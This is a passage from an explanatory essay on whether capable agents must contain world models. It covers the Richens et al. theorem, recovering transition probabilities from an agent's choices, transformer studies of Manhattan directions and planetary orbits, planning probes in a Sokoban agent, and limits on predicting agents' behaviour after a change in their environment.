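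Harwood and colleagues, whose measurement of the information in an optimal policy appeared earlier, make a related criticism in *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal guide to their paper. They point out that the 2025 theorem relies on goals that involve making each transition many times. They consider maximising a reward a more conventional goal, and an optimal policy for one such reward reveals far less about the environment. They add that many goals do not require full information about the world, so an agent's success at them is no reason to infer a full internal model.

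They think it reasonable to conjecture that information in an agent's actions has some counterpart in whatever produces those actions. But they say their result is a long way from showing that this counterpart has the structure of anything people would want to call a world model.

### Beliefs that fit the choices

Philosophers and economists have long used *representation theorems* to infer beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage's well-known theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they choose as if they had definite probabilities and a utility for each outcome, and were maximising expected utility. The theorem derives those probabilities from the preferences.

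As Richens and colleagues point out, this does not show whether the probabilities are true. Suppose an agent is convinced that p is 0.8 on the machine where it is really 0.3. If its preferences are consistent, Savage's method attributes the belief 0.8 to it, but the agent may still do very badly. With ten trials and k = 5, it will bet on more than five openings because it thinks the chance of that is 97 per cent, when the chance is really 5 per cent. The 2025 theorem excludes this agent because it covers only agents that succeed in the real environment.

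A representation theorem also does not show that the agent has beliefs at all. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that presses buttons at random. An observer may be able to find a utility function and probabilities that fit its behaviour, for instance by supposing that it values all outcomes equally, but the agent does not need a world model to behave this way.

The two approaches also use different evidence. Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank all of its options, while the 2025 theorem requires only the agent's choice for each goal. Richens and colleagues add that Savage's rationality assumptions are strong and that most current AI systems do not satisfy them.

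### Recovering a model that may be false

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of their theorem that recovers the agent's own model, whether or not it is accurate. They define the failure rate using the transition probabilities in the agent's model, M, instead of the real ones. The agent must achieve at least (1 − δ) of the best possible success according to M. A positive δ allows for imperfect planning. The rest of the theorem, including its error bound, is unchanged, but the procedure now returns an estimate of M.

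With ten trials, the agent that believes p is 0.8 switches from red to green at k = 8, and the procedure returns 0.8. The procedure has estimated the agent's belief well, but not p itself.

If an agent achieves nearly the best possible success both in the real environment and according to its own model, the number that the observer calculates is close to both the true probability and the agent's belief. The belief must therefore be close to the true probability. With 100 trials and δ = 0, the general bound puts the calculated number within 0.05 of each, so the agent's belief can be wrong by at most 0.1.

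This variant can identify what the agent's model contains, but it cannot show that the agent has one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model and behaves consistently with it. The assumption matters because the table agent makes exactly the choices of an agent that believes p is about 0.3. The procedure would therefore attribute that belief to the table agent, although no part of that agent predicts anything.

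An observer can at least test whether an agent's answers are consistent. A table for the 100 width-2 goals, filled in at random, could contain any of about 10³⁰ patterns of answers, and only 64 of those fit an agent that is optimal according to some value of p. An agent whose answers form one of the 64 almost certainly did not get them by chance, so they probably have a common source. But the agent would press the same buttons whether it consulted a value of p each time or used a table that an engineer had filled in by working out all 100 answers from one value of p.

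## What behaviour of a trained system would count as evidence?

The proof of Theorem 1 estimates each transition probability from the agent's first presses, and the same procedure works as a test. As Richens and colleagues point out, the test requires no access to the agent's internal workings, so an observer could use it on a system whose developers keep its network private.

The observer looks at the agent's choices rather than its successes, so each attempt can stop once the agent has pressed a button. Measuring success would take much longer. If the best possible chance on a goal is 0.65, an observer needs about 340 attempts to tell the best agent from one that falls 10 per cent short, even accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing the shortfall. The two-button machine's 180 counting goals would then take about 61,000 attempts, whereas finding the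 switching points takes only 72 questions, four for each transition. Measuring success would be impractical on long width-2 goals, where even the best agent almost never succeeds.

However, the agent has to accept the goals, and many trained systems accept none or only one narrow kind. Richens and colleagues list several recent agents that can pursue, without further training, new goals written in linear temporal logic, and suggest using the procedure to recover those agents' models and debug their behaviour. A language model could read a counting goal in English, but the observer would then have to check that the model acts on the choice it states.

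As of October 2026, no published study appears to have recovered transition probabilities from a language model or a robot by querying its choices. The 2025 paper's experiment used small simulated agents with explicit models.

### How many questions would it take?

An environment with 20 states and five actions, the size used in that experiment, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 trials, the switching point for each probability has 51 possible values, so a binary search finds it in six questions. Recovering the full model therefore takes about 12,000 questions. If each action has at most five possible outcomes and the observer knows which they are, 3,000 questions are enough.

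Testing an agent that randomises takes far longer, because the observer must repeat each question to find out which button the agent prefers. With 100 repeats, the total rises to 1.2 million questions, or two weeks at one question a second. If the agent presses the better button only six times in ten, it will still press the worse one more often on about 2 per cent of questions. One such error early in a binary search confines the rest of the search to the wrong range.

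The number of questions also grows with the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and five actions, the observer would need 30 million questions, not counting repeats. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable procedures to future work.

An observer can avoid most of this work by testing only the transitions that matter. Lu and colleagues recommend judging each transition separately, because they think no general agent performs equally well at every task. They look for a low failure rate on short goals about that transition, instead of a loose guarantee at great depth. Testing ten transitions with 50 trials each would take 60 questions.

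### What can a finite number of answers establish?

No finite test can show that an agent stays within a given failure rate on every goal in a very large class. If an agent passes on 300 goals drawn at random, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on no more than about 1 per cent of the class. But 1 per cent of the width-2 goals of depth 21 is about 4 × 10⁹³ goals, and complete failure on just one would make δ equal to 1. An average failure rate like Nayebi's is easier to test because it can be estimated from a random sample.

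The observer could instead test all the goals that a proof uses, because there are few of them. But if the developers trained the agent on those goals, it may have memorised the answers.

The procedure returns an estimate for every agent, so the estimate itself is not evidence of a model either. The observer must compare the estimates with the true probabilities, which the designer of a simulation knows and which an experimenter can otherwise measure by repeating the action and counting the results. If an agent's switching point with ten trials is a random value from 0 to 10, it will be correct for a given transition one time in eleven, and for all 18 of the machine's transitions about one time in 6 × 10¹⁸.

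The observer can also test the estimate by predicting choices that weren't used to make it. Suppose an agent switches at k = 3 in ten trials, so that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.355 if the agent is optimal. From this range, the observer can predict its choice on four of the six width-2 goals listed earlier. For example, it should prefer one opening to eight failures, and three failures to two openings. If it chooses otherwise, its answers to the counting goals probably came from something specific to those goals. An agent choosing at random would match all four predictions one time in 16, so the observer would want many more predictions of this kind.

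The procedure's results are hardest to check where they would be most useful. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract models from capable agents in environments they cannot model themselves, and use those models to check whether plans are safe. Nobody knows the true probabilities in such environments, so an observer can test whether the agent's answers are consistent and whether its plans succeed, but has to take its competence at untested goals on trust.

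The test can also miss a model that exists, so poor performance is weak evidence that an agent has no model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a good model but make mistakes in planning, so that its choices do not reveal what it knows. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model inferred models of small environments from recorded actions and observations. In the Four Rooms environment, models that exactly matched the true one led to a return of only 0.049, when 0.639 was possible. The agent was limited by how well it could track the hidden state and by its small planning budget.

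### Good directions from an incoherent map

Good performance is also weak evidence of a world model if the tests are narrow. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

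One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes based on taxi journeys. A second transformer learned from 31 million routes calculated after random changes to the street lengths, and a third learned from 91 million random walks. All three almost always proposed a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of test journeys.

Making a legal next move is weak evidence that a system has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

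Their own tests cover longer continuations. Two journeys that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should have exactly the same legal continuations. The *compression* score measures how well a transformer's predictions fit this rule. They also measured whether the transformer could distinguish journeys that had reached different places, and whether it could still reach the destination when they replaced some of its turns with random legal ones.

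| Training routes | Intersection decoded | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 50% chance of a detour per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With even a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of the first transformer's routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly 68 per cent of routes of that length would meet no detour, so it probably recovered from very few of the detours it met.

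The researchers also tried to draw a map that fitted the directions from the third transformer, which coped best with detours. Some of the map's streets ran in impossible directions, and others would need flyovers. The researchers then took directions from the true map and added errors at the transformer's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the incoherence of the transformer's map.

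The compression score may make the transformers look worse than the routes they produce would. It counts any continuation whose turns each have a probability above 1 per cent, including turns that a transformer would never take if it always took the most likely one. The failures after detours are stronger evidence, because they are errors in routes that the transformer produced.

This is consistent with Theorem 1. An agent that gave the shortest route between every pair of intersections, about 21 million pairs in all, would reveal almost the whole map, because the shortest route between two neighbours is usually a single street. The first transformer did well on average on journeys like those in its training data, which is a much weaker condition than a low failure rate on every pair. The study does not make this comparison, but it follows from the definitions. The transformers also could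 not accept the goals in the proof, such as going east and then arriving at a particular intersection more than three times in ten trials.

The transformer trained on random walks had the broadest training, which helped it handle detours much better than the others. The same pattern appeared in transformers trained on the board game Othello. After forced moves, one trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly legal games, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. This fits the idea that a wider range of situations requires a fuller model, although the random-walk transformer's map was still incoherent.

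### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

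The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the force on each planet. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that described the transformer's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass. When the researchers gave another predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

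This system failed to meet the theorems' conditions in a more basic way than the taxi transformers did. It chose no actions and pursued no goals, so the theorems do not imply that it should have a model. It did have a model in one respect, because it predicted very accurately what would happen next, but its knowledge was not in a form that helped with a related task. Accurate prediction of one quantity is therefore not evidence that a system can use what it has learned to predict another.

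The poor transfer does not prove that the information was absent, because further training might have failed to use it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, which it describes as still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

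Their experiments with Othello suggest that such systems instead learn only what their task requires. A network was trained further to predict the full board from the list of moves. Many of its predicted boards were wrong but had the same legal next moves as the true board, so the network had apparently kept enough information to choose a legal move, but not the rest. This is expected from the earlier arguments about narrow goals, because a system that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

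### A plan inside a puzzle player

Some agents learn more than their training explicitly requires. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent trained for 250 million moves and was model-free, meaning that it had no component designed to predict the effects of its actions.

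The researchers looked inside the agent for the direction from which it would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They tried to read these directions from the network's internal activity using *linear probes*, simple decoders that take weighted sums of that activity. A probe with only 160 parameters, reading the activity at a single square, did far better than a similar probe that received the visible board. The agent had therefore already done most of the computation needed to predict its future moves, and the probe only had to read the result.

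The directions decoded across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some of these routes changed when the agent's original plan would not work. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving.

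A probe can show that information is present in an agent, but not that the agent uses it. A probe could find the taxi transformers' current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, yet the transformers still got lost after detours. To test whether an agent used such information, Bush and colleagues changed its internal activity and watched what it did.

The researchers designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the activity in the agent's network so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with the appropriate direction. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of a similar size. They tried intervening on each of the network's three layers.

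| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so their averages are imprecise. But the large differences in the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent uses the decoded plans to choose its moves.

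Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent calculates its answers or looks them up, because both kinds of agent may press the same buttons. An intervention can distinguish them by changing something inside the agent while the environment stays the same. Suppose a researcher finds a value of 0.3 inside the agent for the two-button machine and changes it to 0.8. If the agent calculates its choices from this value, its switching point with ten trials should move from 3 to 8, and its choices on width-2 goals should change to match. If the agent uses a lookup table instead, changing one entry changes only one answer.

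Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be circular. To interpret an intervention, researchers may assume that an agent responds sensibly to changes in its model, which comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is less of a concern when researchers measure the response instead of assuming it. The Sokoban interventions could have failed, and many of the first-layer interventions on boxes did.

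However, the study found a plan rather than a full set of transition probabilities. The probes revealed what the agent was going to do and where the boxes would go as a result, but not whether the agent could predict the effect of every move in every position. The agent's network also had an internal grid that matched the board, which may have made the plan easier to learn and find. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan.

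Theorem 1 would not have predicted this result, because the agent had only one kind of goal and Sokoban is not a communicating environment, since some pushes cannot be undone. The theorem gives conditions under which a policy must contain a model. An agent can acquire something similar without meeting those conditions, so failing to meet them is not evidence that it has no model.

### Will the agent behave the same way elsewhere?

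A model recovered from behaviour in one environment may not predict what the agent will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much can be predicted under generous assumptions. It assumes that the agent has a causal model, always takes the best action according to that model, and is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every action in the original environment. The observer can see all of those results but not the model.

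The main example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. Forty per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. With treatment A, 20 per cent of all patients have both healthy blood pressure and a good outcome, compared with 40 per cent with treatment B. Which treatment will the system choose if all patients start taking a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure?

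The records do not show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond to the change. If they all did well with A and badly with B, A would have a success rate of 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. If the reverse were true, A would have 20 per cent and B 100 per cent. Either belief fits everything the system and the observer have seen, so the observer cannot rule out either choice, even though the system is optimal by its own model and has made no errors in the original environment.

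Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such a prediction is possible. In this simple case, the observer can rule out A if B's advantage among patients who already had healthy blood pressure, measured as a share of all patients, is greater than the share who did not. In the example, the advantage is 20 percentage points, which is too small because 60 per cent of patients did not have healthy blood pressure. If 90 per cent already had it, the same advantage would be enough, because the remaining 10 per cent could not reverse it. Behaviour is easier to predict after a change that makes a common situation universal than after one that creates a rare or new situation.

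They also show that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. These limits apply even with unlimited data from the original environment. To know how the agent will act after a change, an observer must test it under that change or examine its internal model.
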